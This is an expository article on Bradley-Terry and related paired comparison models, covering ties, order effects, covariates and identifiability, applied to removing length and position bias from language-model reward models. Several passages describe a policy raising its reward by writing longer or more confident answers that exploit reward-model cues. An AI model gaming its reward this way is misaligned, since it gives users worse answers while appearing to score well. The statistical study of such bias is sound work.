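# Paired comparison models with nuisance covariates for debiasing learned reward functions

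## What are paired comparison models, and what counts as a nuisance?

A paired comparison model is a statistical model for data in which items are compared two at a time and one of them wins. The items may be chess players, soft drinks, universities or answers written by a language model. The model assigns each item a score and converts the difference between two scores into the probability that one item beats the other. Paired comparisons are practical because people find it easier to compare two objects than to rank a whole list, as Cattelan (2012) notes in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*.

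Developers of language models now use the same mathematics to turn human judgments of text into a training signal. But people judge text on more than its quality. They may favour the longer answer, the one with bullet points, or the one they saw first, and a score fitted to their choices will reflect those preferences too.

### The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models

The Bradley-Terry model gives each item i a positive strength πᵢ and sets

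P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. It is usually more convenient to work with the logarithm of the strength, λᵢ = log πᵢ, which will be the item's score from here on. The formula then becomes

P(i beats j) = σ(λᵢ − λⱼ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equivalently, the log-odds of a win (the logarithm of the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing) equal the difference between the two scores. In the example that difference is log 3, or about 1.10. Because log-odds add along a chain of comparisons, odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1, and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time, even if A and C have never met. This is a strong assumption, and Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) show in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* that the whole model can be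 derived from it.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, write the model as a logistic regression with one predictor per item. For a match between i and j, the predictor for i is +1, the predictor for j is −1 and all the others are 0. The coefficients are the items' scores. Since the predictors in every match sum to zero, adding 5 to every score changes no probability. Only differences between scores matter, so, as Cattelan points out, two people can give exactly the same preferences even if one likes every item and the other dislikes them all. Analysts therefore fix the level of the scores by convention, either by making them sum to zero or by setting one chosen item's score to zero.

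The Thurstone model rests on a story about perception. Each time an observer looks at an item, the observer's reaction lands somewhere on a mental scale, scattered in a normal curve around the item's true score μᵢ. The item with the larger reaction wins. The difference between two such reactions also follows a normal curve, so with a suitable choice of units

P(i beats j) = Φ(μᵢ − μⱼ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Cattelan fits this model to the choices of 303 economics students in Vienna, whom researchers asked where they would rather spend a semester abroad, with six universities in 15 pairs. Stockholm serves as the zero. London then scores 0.982 and Paris 0.561, so the model makes London the winner over Paris with probability Φ(0.421) = 0.66. The raw count agrees: 186 students chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference, which comes to 66% for London after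 splitting the undecided evenly. For London against Stockholm the agreement is looser, 84% in the model and 86% among the students. Some slack is inevitable when five free numbers stand in for fifteen proportions. They can do so only if the preferences line up along a single scale, and a rock-paper-scissors pattern would defeat either model.

Hamilton and colleagues report that the two curves usually produce very similar fitted models in practice. In the A, B and C example, switching from the logistic curve to the normal one changes A's chance against C from 85.7% to 86.5%. Work on language models mostly uses the logistic curve.

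The psychologist Louis Thurstone published his model in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* in 1927, and his examples included judging the excellence of handwriting specimens. The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the logistic version in 1929 (some authors say 1928), in a paper on measuring the strength of players in chess tournaments. Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928* calls Zermelo's paper "far ahead of its time" and describes the field as mostly dormant for the next 25 years. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the logistic model in 1952, and it was named after them. *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes* (David and Edwards, 2001) reports that statisticians noticed Zermelo's work only in the mid-1960s.

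### From a table of scores to a reward model

A table with one score per item works well when there are few items and many comparisons, as on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between the answers of two language models. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, report 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 per model.

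In language model training, by contrast, the items are individual answers. Each answer typically appears in only one comparison, so N answers come with N/2 comparisons, but estimating a separate score for each answer takes at least on the order of N log N. There are therefore too few comparisons to estimate a table of scores, and a table would not help anyway because the goal is to score new answers that have never been compared.

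The way out is an old one. In 1973 Springall replaced each item's free-standing score with a weighted sum of its covariates, meaning measured features of the item. The model then becomes a logistic regression on the differences between two items' features, and it can score an item it has no results for. A reward model takes the same step with a neural network in place of the weighted sum. The network takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number r(x, y), and the probability that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

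P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction. Engineers take an existing language model and attach a small linear layer that converts its internal state at the end of the answer into one number. They then adjust the network to minimise the average, over all pairs in the preference data, of the loss

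−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where y⁺ is the answer the judge chose and y⁻ the one the judge rejected. This is just the negative log-likelihood of the Bradley-Terry model. When the two answers have equal rewards the loss is log 2, about 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by 2 and rises to 2.13 if it trails by 2. Differences are again all that count, and because the two answers in a pair normally share a prompt, the zero point can drift from one prompt to the next without affecting the loss.

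The loss has no term for quality as such. The network takes the entire text as input, and any feature that helps predict which answer the judges picked will lower the loss. A statistician using Springall's model had to choose which covariates to enter, but a reward model's input contains them all from the start, including length.

The reward model then takes the place of the human judges. The policy, which is the language model that developers actually want to improve, produces answers to a stock of prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards answers with higher scores. Formally, the aim is to maximise

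E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty on the distance between the policy π and its starting point π_ref. Developers measure this distance with a standard measure called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and β sets how heavy the penalty is. Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective", and the penalty is needed because optimizing a policy too hard against a proxy leads to high scores and poor answers. But the penalty only discourages movement away from π_ref. If longer answers earn higher rewards, the policy can still easily increase its reward by lengthening its answers.

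### Ratings, rewards and verdicts

In this literature, "score" can mean a rating, a reward or a verdict. A *rating* is one of the λ's above, a single number that summarises thousands of comparisons involving a player or a whole language model, and it is the number shown on a leaderboard. A *reward* is the output of the network r(x, y) for one answer to one prompt. A *verdict* is the output of a judge model, a language model that developers use in place of a person to choose the better of two answers.

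Lambert reproduces a well-known set of instructions for such a judge, from a chat evaluation called MT-Bench. The judge model receives a user's question and two answers, writes a short explanation, and ends with the letter of the better answer, A or B, or with C for a tie. Analysts treat these verdicts as data and fit a Bradley-Terry model to them, as they do with human votes. Ratings and rewards are estimated from the verdicts, so a bias in the verdicts will appear in both unless someone removes it.

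The MT-Bench instructions are meant to prevent the problem by telling the judge model to avoid position biases, ignore the length of the responses, and not favour certain names for the assistants.

### Nuisance attributes

In this literature, a nuisance attribute is a feature that sways judgments but that the user of the score does not want rewarded. Position, length and names are all candidates. A derivation by Sun and colleagues helps pinpoint where such a feature causes problems. They suppose that every answer has a true value r, and that each annotator adds a personal bias b to it before choosing the answer with the higher total. If, for every pair of answers, the difference in b follows a standard logistic distribution, the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly.

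That condition is demanding because the biases must cancel out on average for every pair of answers. Idiosyncratic tastes might well cancel out, but a taste that most annotators share will not. Suppose that annotators tend to prefer longer answers, and write m(y) for the shared part of their bias. The log-odds of a win are then the difference in r + m, so the reward model will learn r + m. If two answers are equally good but the longer one has a shared advantage of 0.4 in log-odds, the longer answer wins 60% of the time, and a perfectly fitted reward model scores it 0.4 higher. More data of the same kind will make the estimate of that 0.4 more precise but won't remove the bias.

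Some nuisance attributes belong to the presentation. The obvious one is position, meaning whether an answer came first or second, which is similar to playing at home in sport or playing white in chess. Swapping the two answers on the screen gives the advantage to the other one, though neither text has changed. Other nuisance attributes, such as length, formatting and tone, belong to the item itself. Lambert's list of things to watch for in preference data includes verbosity, formatting habits, flattery of the user, and a tendency to judge a whole answer by its opening. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

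An experimenter can show answers in random order, but cannot assign length at random without rewriting the answers. The usual reward model scores one answer at a time and has no input for position, so a position effect can distort the votes it learns from but gives the policy nothing to exploit. If the reward model learns to favor longer or more confident answers, however, the policy can raise its score by writing them.

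A reward model that relies on such features is doing what it was trained to do. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes reward models that exploit surface cues that do predict the chosen answer in the preference data. This is a problem only if someone wants the reward to measure something other than which answer is likely to be chosen.

Calling an attribute a nuisance is a choice about what the score is for, and the votes don't determine that choice. Thurstone recognized this early, noting in *Three Psychophysical Laws* that his method has no objective criterion for a correct judgment and that its proportions are "merely proportions of similar judgments". Cattelan reviews later applications that made the choice each way. Ellermeier, Mader and Daniel entered roughness and sharpness as covariates to learn what makes a sound unpleasant, so the covariate effect was the finding. In Agresti's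 analysis of baseball results, the extra term is home advantage, which is a nuisance to anyone comparing the strength of teams.

For text, it is often hard to decide what counts as a nuisance. Position is the easy case, since probably no one wants an answer rewarded for coming first. Style is harder. Lambert argues that it is part of what makes an answer valuable, and gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply briskly says to practise, sleep and stop overthinking it; another offers similar advice warmly. With tone stripped out of the score, the two replies will rate nearly the same, though most people in a panic would not rate them that way. Length can also be either a nuisance or part of an answer's quality. Lambert cites Starling Beta, a 2024 chat model that climbed ten places on the Arena leaderboard after preference training while its answers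 grew longer, and judges that the added length helped the people rating it. A developer who wants satisfied users may count some of that length as quality, while one who wants to measure factual accuracy will probably want to remove its effect from the score.

Once the user of a score has decided which attributes to exclude, the model can include terms for them. Sports statisticians routinely do this for home advantage. They add a term for it to the log-odds, estimate it together with the teams' strengths, and report the strengths without it. The same approach for text would add terms for position, length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model and keep what remains as the score. However, home advantage depends on the match, and a team plays both at home and away. An answer has only one length, and it may be long because it is good. It is therefore unclear whether extra terms can remove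 the nuisance without also removing differences in quality.

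## How do order effects, ties and covariates enter the model?

The plain Bradley-Terry model uses only the two items' scores. When a taster compares two drinks, it can't account for which one was sipped first, allow a tie when the taster can't tell them apart, or use anything known about the drinks themselves. Statisticians have since extended the model to do all three, and the extensions fit together well enough that the full model can be built one term at a time.

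### An advantage for going first

In 1977 Davidson and Beaver proposed multiplying the strength of the first item by a constant γ. If i comes first, then

P(i beats j) = γπᵢ / (γπᵢ + πⱼ).

Multiplying the first item's odds of winning by γ adds δ = log γ to its log-odds. The log-odds that i beats j are therefore λᵢ − λⱼ + δ when i comes first and λᵢ − λⱼ − δ when i comes second. If δ is 0.2, then γ is 1.22, and the first of two equally good items wins 55% of the time.

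Papers differ in how they define the size of the order effect. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (Glickman, 2025) writes the shift as α/2, so α is the whole difference between playing white and playing black. An order shift of 0.2 is an α of 0.4 in that notation.

The shift is constant in log-odds but not in probability. With δ = 0.2, moving from second position to first raises an item's chance of beating an equally scored item from 45% to 55%. For an item that leads by 3 in score, the same move raises the chance only from 94.3% to 96.1%, which seems sensible because that item was already very likely to win.

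Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, describes an older version, proposed by Beaver and Gokhale in 1975, that adds a constant to the first item's strength and subtracts it from the second's. The constant must be smaller than the weaker item's strength, or some probabilities become negative. Bradley prefers the multiplier, which only has to be positive and keeps the win probability a function of the ratio of the two strengths.

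The main assumption is that δ is the same for every pair. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, show how to drop it by treating "team i at home" and "team i on the road" as separate competitors, each with its own strength. A league of 20 teams then needs 40 strengths instead of 20 and a γ. They observe that a single home effect is often consistent with the data, but add that there may be too few games to show otherwise. Bradley goes further and gives every pair its own order effect, which makes it possible to test whether a common one is adequate. A common effect could easily fail this test on text. A reader who tires during the second of two long answers might favor the first but show no such preference when both answers are short, in which case a single δ would describe neither situation.

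### Ties as differences too small to notice

Judges often choose "no preference" when they are allowed to. An easy way to handle these ties is to count each one as half a win for both sides. Butler and Whelan point out that this violates the model's assumption about how the data arise, though it can work well for an analyst who wants only the strengths, not the outcome probabilities.

*Some aspects of paired-comparison experiments* (1959), a thesis from the Virginia Polytechnic Institute, objects to forbidding ties on the ground that this amounts to assuming that judges can perceive every difference, however small. It proposes a threshold instead, and Glenn and David published a model of this kind in 1960. As in the Thurstone model, the difference between the judge's two reactions follows a normal curve centred on μᵢ − μⱼ. The judge names a winner only if that difference is larger than some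 τ in either direction. Weng (1960), in *A Comparison of Two Scaling Procedures in Paired-Comparison Experiments Involving Ties*, sets out the resulting probabilities:

P(i wins) = Φ(μᵢ − μⱼ − τ)

P(j wins) = Φ(μⱼ − μᵢ − τ)

P(tie) = Φ(μᵢ − μⱼ + τ) − Φ(μᵢ − μⱼ − τ).

Cattelan fits this model to the Vienna students' choices between universities and estimates τ at 0.153. London's lead over Paris is now 0.432, and the model gives probabilities of 61% for London, 28% for Paris and 11% for no preference. The scores are close to those Cattelan obtained by splitting the ties evenly, but they might have differed more if more students had been undecided.

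Rao and Kupper put the same threshold into the Bradley-Terry model in 1967. They argued that some judges have no real preference because their "sense of perception is not sharp enough" to detect a small difference, a passage that Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, quote. If the threshold on the log-odds scale is η, and θ = e^η, then

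P(i wins) = σ(λᵢ − λⱼ − η) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + θπⱼ)

P(j wins) = σ(λⱼ − λᵢ − η) = πⱼ / (πⱼ + θπᵢ)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1)πᵢπⱼ / [(πᵢ + θπⱼ)(πⱼ + θπᵢ)].

At θ = 1 ties disappear and the Bradley-Terry model comes back. At θ = 3 two equal items tie half the time.

A threshold model can have as many thresholds as the answer scale needs, so the analyst adds more if judges may answer "much better", "slightly better" or "no preference". *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (Agresti, 1992) develops models for scales of this type with up to seven grades. *Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models* (2024) treats the Bradley-Terry, Thurstone and Rao-Kupper models as one family whose members differ only in the curve and the thresholds.

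### Ties as a third option

Davidson's 1970 model starts from Luce's choice axiom instead of a threshold. Under the axiom, the odds between two options do not depend on what other options are available, so adding "no preference" as an option should leave the odds of i against j at πᵢ to πⱼ. Davidson also required the probability of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities (the square root of their product).

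Those two requirements are enough to determine the model. By the axiom, the win probabilities must be cπᵢ and cπⱼ for some number c. The tie probability is then ν times the square root of their product, or νc√(πᵢπⱼ). The three probabilities have to sum to one, which fixes c:

P(i wins) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ))

P(j wins) = πⱼ / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ))

P(tie) = ν√(πᵢπⱼ) / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ)).

The tie parameter ν is zero when judges never declare ties. Two equal items tie with probability ν/(2 + ν), and ties become rarer as the difference in the items' strengths grows. Chen and colleagues write the tie weight as 2ν, so ν = 0.6 here corresponds to ν = 0.3 in their formulas. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) extends this construction to choices among more than two items.

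In Davidson's model, the two win probabilities have the same denominator, which contains the tie parameter ν. The denominator cancels in their ratio, so the odds of a win for i rather than j are πᵢ to πⱼ, however often the judges tie. In the Rao-Kupper model, the denominators are πᵢ + θπⱼ and πⱼ + θπᵢ, which differ unless πᵢ = πⱼ or θ = 1, so θ stays in the odds.

The tie threshold θ in the Rao-Kupper model can have a large effect on the odds of winning. Take two items with strengths 3 and 1. With no ties, the stronger one wins at odds of 3 to 1. With θ = 2 it wins 60% of the time and loses 14%, which is 4.2 to 1. With θ = 3 it wins 50% and loses 10%, or 5 to 1. A wider threshold turns narrow wins into ties, and a larger share of the weaker item's wins are narrow. In Davidson's model the odds stay at 3 to 1 for any ν.

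The choice of tie model matters to anyone who discards ties before fitting, as developers often do when training language models on preference pairs. If Davidson's model is right, the decided comparisons follow the ordinary Bradley-Terry model with the same scores, so discarding ties loses information but introduces no bias. If Rao and Kupper's model is right with θ = 3, the analyst will report a gap of log 5, or 1.61, where the true gap is log 3, or 1.10. The analyst can recover the true gap by counting ties as losses for the stronger item, then as wins, and averaging the two log-odds. The stronger item's win rate is 50% in the first case and 90% in the second, so the log-odds are 0 and 2.20, and their mean is 1.10.

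Bradley calls the choice between Davidson's model and Rao and Kupper's "a matter of intuitive appeal" and reports that they give very similar results in applications. That is probably true of the fitted probabilities, but the scores are on different scales. Suppose i beats j 48% of the time, loses 29% and ties 23%. The score gap is 0.50 under Davidson's model and 0.41 under Rao and Kupper's. Two leaderboards could therefore agree on their predictions but show different spreads of ratings because they use different models for ties.

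How much ties matter depends on the analyst's goal. Bradley cites a 1952 result by Hemelrijk that the sign test, which tests whether judges favour one of two items, is most powerful when ties are left out. But a firm estimating its potential market share can't ignore customers who have no preference.

Both models, like Glenn and David's, use one tie parameter for all pairs and assume that the probability of a tie depends on the items only through the difference between their scores. The Vienna data seem to conflict with this assumption. Barcelona's score is close to both Milan's and St. Gallen's, and Cattelan's estimates imply that about 12% of students should have had no preference in either comparison. But 67 of 303 students (22%) were undecided between Milan and Barcelona, and only 25 (8%) between St. Gallen and Barcelona. Perhaps the students saw Milan and Barcelona as more alike. If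 so, ties reflect similarity as well as equal merit, and two near-identical answers from a language model should tie more often than two answers that are equally good in different ways.

Weng's results are mixed as well. The Glenn-David model failed a goodness-of-fit test in six of twelve colour perception experiments, when chance would produce about one failure. It also failed in one of four consumer studies of food.

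Butler and Whelan partly remedy this by giving each team its own tendency to tie and replacing ν with √(νᵢνⱼ). They mention a 1990 study in which Joe found that some chess players draw more than others even after allowing for their opponents' strength. Glickman instead lets the tie rate and the order effect change with the players' average strength. Neither change is designed for a pair like Milan and Barcelona, who may tie because of what they have in common.

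### Order and ties together

Order effects and ties can both be present, and Glickman credits David's 1988 book with the model that combines them. (Butler and Whelan say that Davidson and Beaver had already shown how to do it in 1977.) Let s be +1 if item i comes first and −1 if it comes second. The three outcomes then have weights

i wins: exp(λᵢ + sδ/2)

j wins: exp(λⱼ − sδ/2)

tie: ν · exp((λᵢ + λⱼ)/2),

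and the probability of each outcome is its weight divided by the sum of the three. This is Davidson's model with half of the order shift given to one item and half taken from the other. The two halves cancel in the geometric mean, so the weight of a tie does not depend on the order.

In this example, the better item has a score of 0.25 and the worse one −0.25, so the quality gap is 0.5. The order shift δ is 0.2 and the tie parameter ν is 0.6. When the better item comes first, its weight is e^0.35 = 1.42, the worse item's is e^(−0.35) = 0.70, and the tie's is 0.6. Dividing each weight by their total, 2.72, gives the first row of the table. In the second row, the better item comes second, so the exponents are 0.15 and −0.15.

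| Better item shown | Wins | Loses | Ties | Log-odds, win to loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| Second | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.30 |

Ties are slightly more common in the second row because the order effect now favours the worse item and brings the two closer together.

The last column is enough to separate quality from order. The log-odds are the quality gap plus the order shift in one order, and the gap minus the shift in the other. Their mean, (0.70 + 0.30)/2 = 0.5, is therefore the quality gap, and half their difference, (0.70 − 0.30)/2 = 0.2, is the order shift. The tie parameter cancels out of both log-odds, so the calculation still works if judges tie more often in one order than in the other. It does require the order shift to be the same size whichever item goes first. If going first helped the better item by 0.3 but the worse item by only 0.1, the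 log-odds would be 0.8 and 0.4, and the apparent gap would be 0.6 instead of 0.5.

A simpler and common approach is to show each pair equally often in both orders and pool the results. Bradley remarks that neither the additive nor the multiplicative model implies that this is "exactly right". In the example, pooling gives 48.2% wins and 29.3% losses, with log-odds of 0.496, close to the true gap of 0.5. But the error grows with the order effect. If δ were 1.5, the better item would win easily when shown first and usually lose when shown second, and the pooled log-odds would be 0.34. Pooling averages probabilities, and the curve that converts log-odds to probabilities flattens towards its ends, so lopsided results count for too little. Calculating the log-odds for each order and then averaging them gives 0.5 in this case too.

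### Covariates

Home advantage can also serve as the first example of a covariate. Give each side a variable that is 1 if it plays at home and 0 if it does not. The difference between the two sides is then +1 or −1, and multiplying that difference by δ gives the Davidson-Beaver shift. *Statistical ranking with dynamic covariates* (2024) codes it in just this way. With any other measured feature x in place of the home variable, the log-odds that i beats j become

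λᵢ − λⱼ + (xᵢ − xⱼ)v.

The coefficient v is the change in log-odds for each unit by which i exceeds j on the feature. If x is the length of an answer in hundreds of words and v is 0.1, an answer that is 200 words longer than its rival gains 0.2 in log-odds. With several features, each has its own coefficient, and their contributions are added together. Springall's model leaves out the λ's, so the features make up the whole score. Here each item keeps its own score, and v measures what the feature adds to it.

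Fang and colleagues write the model in its general form, which attaches x to an item *in a particular comparison*, so the value can change from one comparison to the next. A covariate is dynamic if it changes between an item's comparisons, such as playing at home, and static if it stays the same in all of them, such as the country a university is in. Cattelan reports another dynamic covariate from research on animal fights, where Stuart-Fox and colleagues counted how many contests each animal had already fought.

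Length can be a static or a dynamic covariate, depending on what the items are. On a leaderboard the items are language models, whose answers vary in length from prompt to prompt, so length is dynamic. In the data for a reward model the items are single answers, each with a fixed length, so length is static.

In Cattelan's university example, the model builds each university's score from static covariates instead of estimating a free score for each. Relative to a specialism in finance, one in economics raises the score by 0.757 and one in management by 0.789. Being in a Latin country lowers it by 0.835. Cattelan fits the model with the normal curve, so these coefficients are on that scale, as is the tie threshold of 0.160. The same predictor works with either curve.

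Features of the judge are harder to include. A student's age is the same whether the student is considering London or Paris, so it drops out of the difference between the two scores and cannot affect the result. For the same reason, a prompt's difficulty has no effect of its own on a comparison of two answers to it. Such a feature can enter only through an interaction, a term that multiplies it by something on which the two items differ. Knowing French adds 0.652 to the score of Paris and nothing to the others. In Cattelan's example, studying management, the specialism in Paris, adds a further 0.238 to that score. A student who speaks English and French and studies management picks London with probability 0.46 and Paris with probability 0.41, and otherwise has no preference. For a student with the same languages but a different subject, the probabilities are 0.55 for London and 0.33 for Paris.

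With text, the natural interaction is between a characteristic of the judge, such as expertise, and a nuisance attribute, such as length. Let z be 1 for an expert annotator and 0 for anyone else. The term (xᵢ − xⱼ)(v + wz) gives length an effect of v among ordinary annotators and v + w among experts, so w is negative if experts favor longer answers less. Position also differs between the two answers, so each group of judges can be given its own order shift in the same way.

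The number of possible terms grows quickly. *BTLLasso* (Schauberger and Tutz, 2017) provides software for entering covariates into Bradley-Terry models and selecting among them. Cattelan describes an approach by Strobl, Wickelmaier and Zeileis that needs no interactions. It splits the judges into groups wherever a feature such as age makes a detectable difference to the scores, then fits a separate Bradley-Terry model to each group. Age can therefore affect the scores without anyone having to specify the form of the effect.

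The linear term assumes that every additional unit of a feature has the same effect, so 100 extra words would matter as much for a 50-word answer as for a 1,000-word one, which is hard to believe. An analyst can instead use the logarithm of length or a flexible curve, although Cattelan warns that estimating a curve reliably may take a lot of data. Fang and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a neural network replaces the linear term. If the items' own scores are then set to zero, the model becomes a reward model.

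The terms are also additive. Unless the model includes an interaction term, extra length adds the same amount to an answer's log-odds of winning whether the answer is shown first or second, and whether it is good or bad. Suppose the better item in the worked example is also 200 words longer. With v still at 0.1 per hundred words, its length adds 0.2. Its log-odds of winning are now 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.9 when it comes first and 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.5 when it comes second. The mean is 0.7 rather than 0.5, because swapping the order cancels the order effect but not the length effect, which is the same in both orders.

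## When can the data separate quality from a nuisance effect?

A model can include a length term even if no data could determine its size. A parameter is identifiable if no two of its values give the same probabilities for all possible observations. *Statistical ranking with dynamic covariates* applies this idea to paired comparisons by holding fixed the list of comparisons and the covariates in each one. The model is identifiable if no two sets of scores and coefficients give the same win probabilities in every comparison on the list.

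This definition does not depend on the results of the comparisons, so an analyst can check identifiability before anyone votes. If the check fails, more votes on the same comparisons will not help. They would make the estimated probabilities more precise, but several explanations would still fit those probabilities equally well.

### Scores have no natural zero

The simplest failure is that adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted comparison probabilities unchanged, so the analyst has to fix the constant by convention. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, recommend making the scores sum to zero because this gives the smallest total variance of the estimated scores.

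One convention is enough only if the comparison graph is connected, meaning that a chain of comparisons links every item to every other. Suppose the members of two chess clubs play only within their own club. Adding 5 to the score of everyone in one club doesn't change the win probabilities in any of these games, so the results can't show which club is stronger, however many games are played. One game between the clubs would connect the graph, but an estimate of the difference between the clubs based on one game would be very imprecise.

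Preference data for reward models contain many groups of answers with no comparisons between them, because annotators normally compare two answers to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that such data leave the level of the reward undetermined for each prompt. An answer about cooking with a reward of 3 is therefore not necessarily better than an answer about tax with a reward of 1. This does little harm in training, because the policy does not choose its prompts and a shift in level adds the same amount to every answer it could give. Sun and colleagues find no inherent advantage in comparing only answers to the same prompt, and comparisons across prompts could determine the levels relative to one another.

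The unit of the scores is a convention too, which the Bradley-Terry model sets by fixing the spread of the noise in the judgments. *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the noise distribution unspecified. Doubling every score, every coefficient and the noise then leaves the probability of each judgment unchanged, so the paper has to fix one coefficient as well as the level of the scores.

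They also give a toy example in which the range of the covariate matters. The quality gap is 1, the noise never exceeds 1 in either direction, and the covariate always favours one side by between 2 and 5. The favoured side wins every time, and any quality gap between 0 and 1 would produce the same results. Similarly, if the longer of two answers always won, the votes would contain no information about a modest difference in quality.

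### Telling a covariate from the scores

For covariates there is a general test. Yan (2025), in *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates*, takes n + 1 items and fixes one score at zero, which leaves n scores and p covariate coefficients to estimate. The comparisons form the rows of two tables. Table X holds the +1 and −1 predictors of the logistic regression, without a column for the item whose score is fixed. In table Z, each row holds the covariate differences for that comparison. The model is identifiable if

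rank(X, Z) = n + p.

The rank of a table is the number of columns left after dropping, one at a time, any column that is a weighted sum of the others that remain. The condition therefore requires that no column be redundant. If one were, the analyst could change its coefficient and adjust the other coefficients to compensate, without changing the log-odds of any comparison.

*Statistical ranking with dynamic covariates* proves that an equivalent condition is necessary as well as sufficient, and splits it into three requirements. The comparison graph must be connected, the covariates must not duplicate one another, and no weighted sum of the covariates may match a set of score differences. The last requirement is usually the problem when the covariate is something like length.

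The example has three language models, A, B and C. We fix A's score at zero and measure length in hundreds of words. In the table's fourth column, A always writes 300 words, B 200 and C 100. In the fifth column, lengths vary from prompt to prompt, and B's and C's answers happen to be equally long when the two are compared.

| Comparison | Column for B | Column for C | Length difference, fixed lengths | Length difference, varying lengths |
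|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A against C | 0 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| B against C | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

With fixed lengths, the length column equals −1 times the column for B plus −2 times the column for C, so the rank is 2 instead of the required 3. With varying lengths, matching the first two rows requires the same weights, but those weights give 1 in the last row, where the length column has 0. The length column is therefore not a combination of the other two, and the length effect is identifiable.

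The length coefficient v is estimated from the discrepancy between a direct comparison and a chain of comparisons. Suppose lengths vary between comparisons, and the log-odds are 0.4 for A against B, 0.2 for B against C and 0.7 for A against C. If length had no effect, A's log-odds against C would be 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, because score differences add along a chain. The length differences along the chain add up to 100 words, while the direct difference is 200 words. The extra 100 words account for the extra 0.1, so v is 0.1 per hundred words. Subtracting the length effects leaves A ahead of B by 0.3 and B ahead of C by 0.2.

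Two matches between the same pair can also separate quality from length. If A beats B at log-odds of 0.4 when A's answers are 100 words longer and 0.3 when the lengths are equal, v is again 0.1. Two models on a leaderboard are usually compared on many prompts, so leaderboards have plenty of such matches.

If each language model always writes answers of one fixed length, no number of votes can separate quality from the effect of length. Suppose item i has score λᵢ and constant length xᵢ, so its total is λᵢ + xᵢv. Replacing v with any other coefficient v′ and the score with λᵢ + xᵢ(v − v′) gives the same total. A's 0.7 lead over C could be 0.5 from quality and 0.2 from length, or 0.7 from quality and none from length. With v at 0.4, it could also be 0.8 from length and −0.1 from quality, which would make C the better model. *Statistical ranking with dynamic covariates* shows that adding static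 covariates to freely estimated scores leaves the maximum likelihood unchanged, so measures of fit can't separate the two either.

If one model always writes 200 words while the length of its rivals' answers varies, v is still identifiable from the rivals' answers. The analyst can then subtract the length effect from that model's score too. But this assumes that length affects judgments of all the models' answers in the same way, which can't be checked for that model because its answers are all the same length.

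Even when answer length varies, it has a static part, which is each model's average length. Suppose A averages 300 words and B 200, with v = 0.1 per 100 words and A ahead by 0.3 at equal length. If the analyst measures each answer's length relative to its own model's average, the fitted v and every predicted probability stay the same, but A's reported lead becomes 0.4. Both leads are correct, since 0.3 applies when the two models write answers of equal length and 0.4 when each writes at its average length. Only departures from these averages help to estimate v, which the analyst then applies to the difference between the averages.

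### Order effects and cycles

An order effect is identifiable under weaker conditions than one might expect. Show a before b, b before c, and c before a, and let the first item gain δ in log-odds each time. The log-odds that the first item wins are

λ_a − λ_b + δ, then λ_b − λ_c + δ, then λ_c − λ_a + δ.

Each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the scores cancel and the three log-odds sum to 3δ. If the log-odds are 0.7, 0.4 and −0.5, they sum to 0.6 and δ is 0.2. Subtracting δ from each gives quality differences of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.7, which sum to zero as they must. Butler and Whelan use the same cancellation for a chain of r teams that returns to its start, where the sum is r times the home effect. The shortest such chain is one pair shown in both orders, which gives a sum of 2δ.

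The advantage of being shown first can be estimated even if each pair always appears in the same order. If items are always shown alphabetically, a precedes b, b precedes c, and a precedes c. Adding the first two log-odds and subtracting the third cancels the quality terms and leaves δ + δ − δ = δ. Yan simulated this design, with every pair compared once and the lower-numbered item always having the advantage. The largest error in the scores from a plain Bradley-Terry model grew rapidly with the size of the advantage and did not shrink as the number of items increased. When the model included the advantage, the error changed only slightly.

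If every pair is shown in alphabetical order, the effect of going first, δ, can be identified, but its estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the probability curve. Suppose the Thurstone model is true, order has no effect, and a leads b by 1 and b leads c by 1. The win probabilities are then 84.1% for a over b, 84.1% for b over c and 97.7% for a over c. On the log-odds scale these are 1.67, 1.67 and 3.76. An analyst using the logistic curve would compute δ = 1.67 + 1.67 − 3.76 = −0.42 and conclude that going first is a considerable handicap. If each pair were shown in both orders, the win rates would be the same either way, and the analyst would correctly estimate δ as zero.

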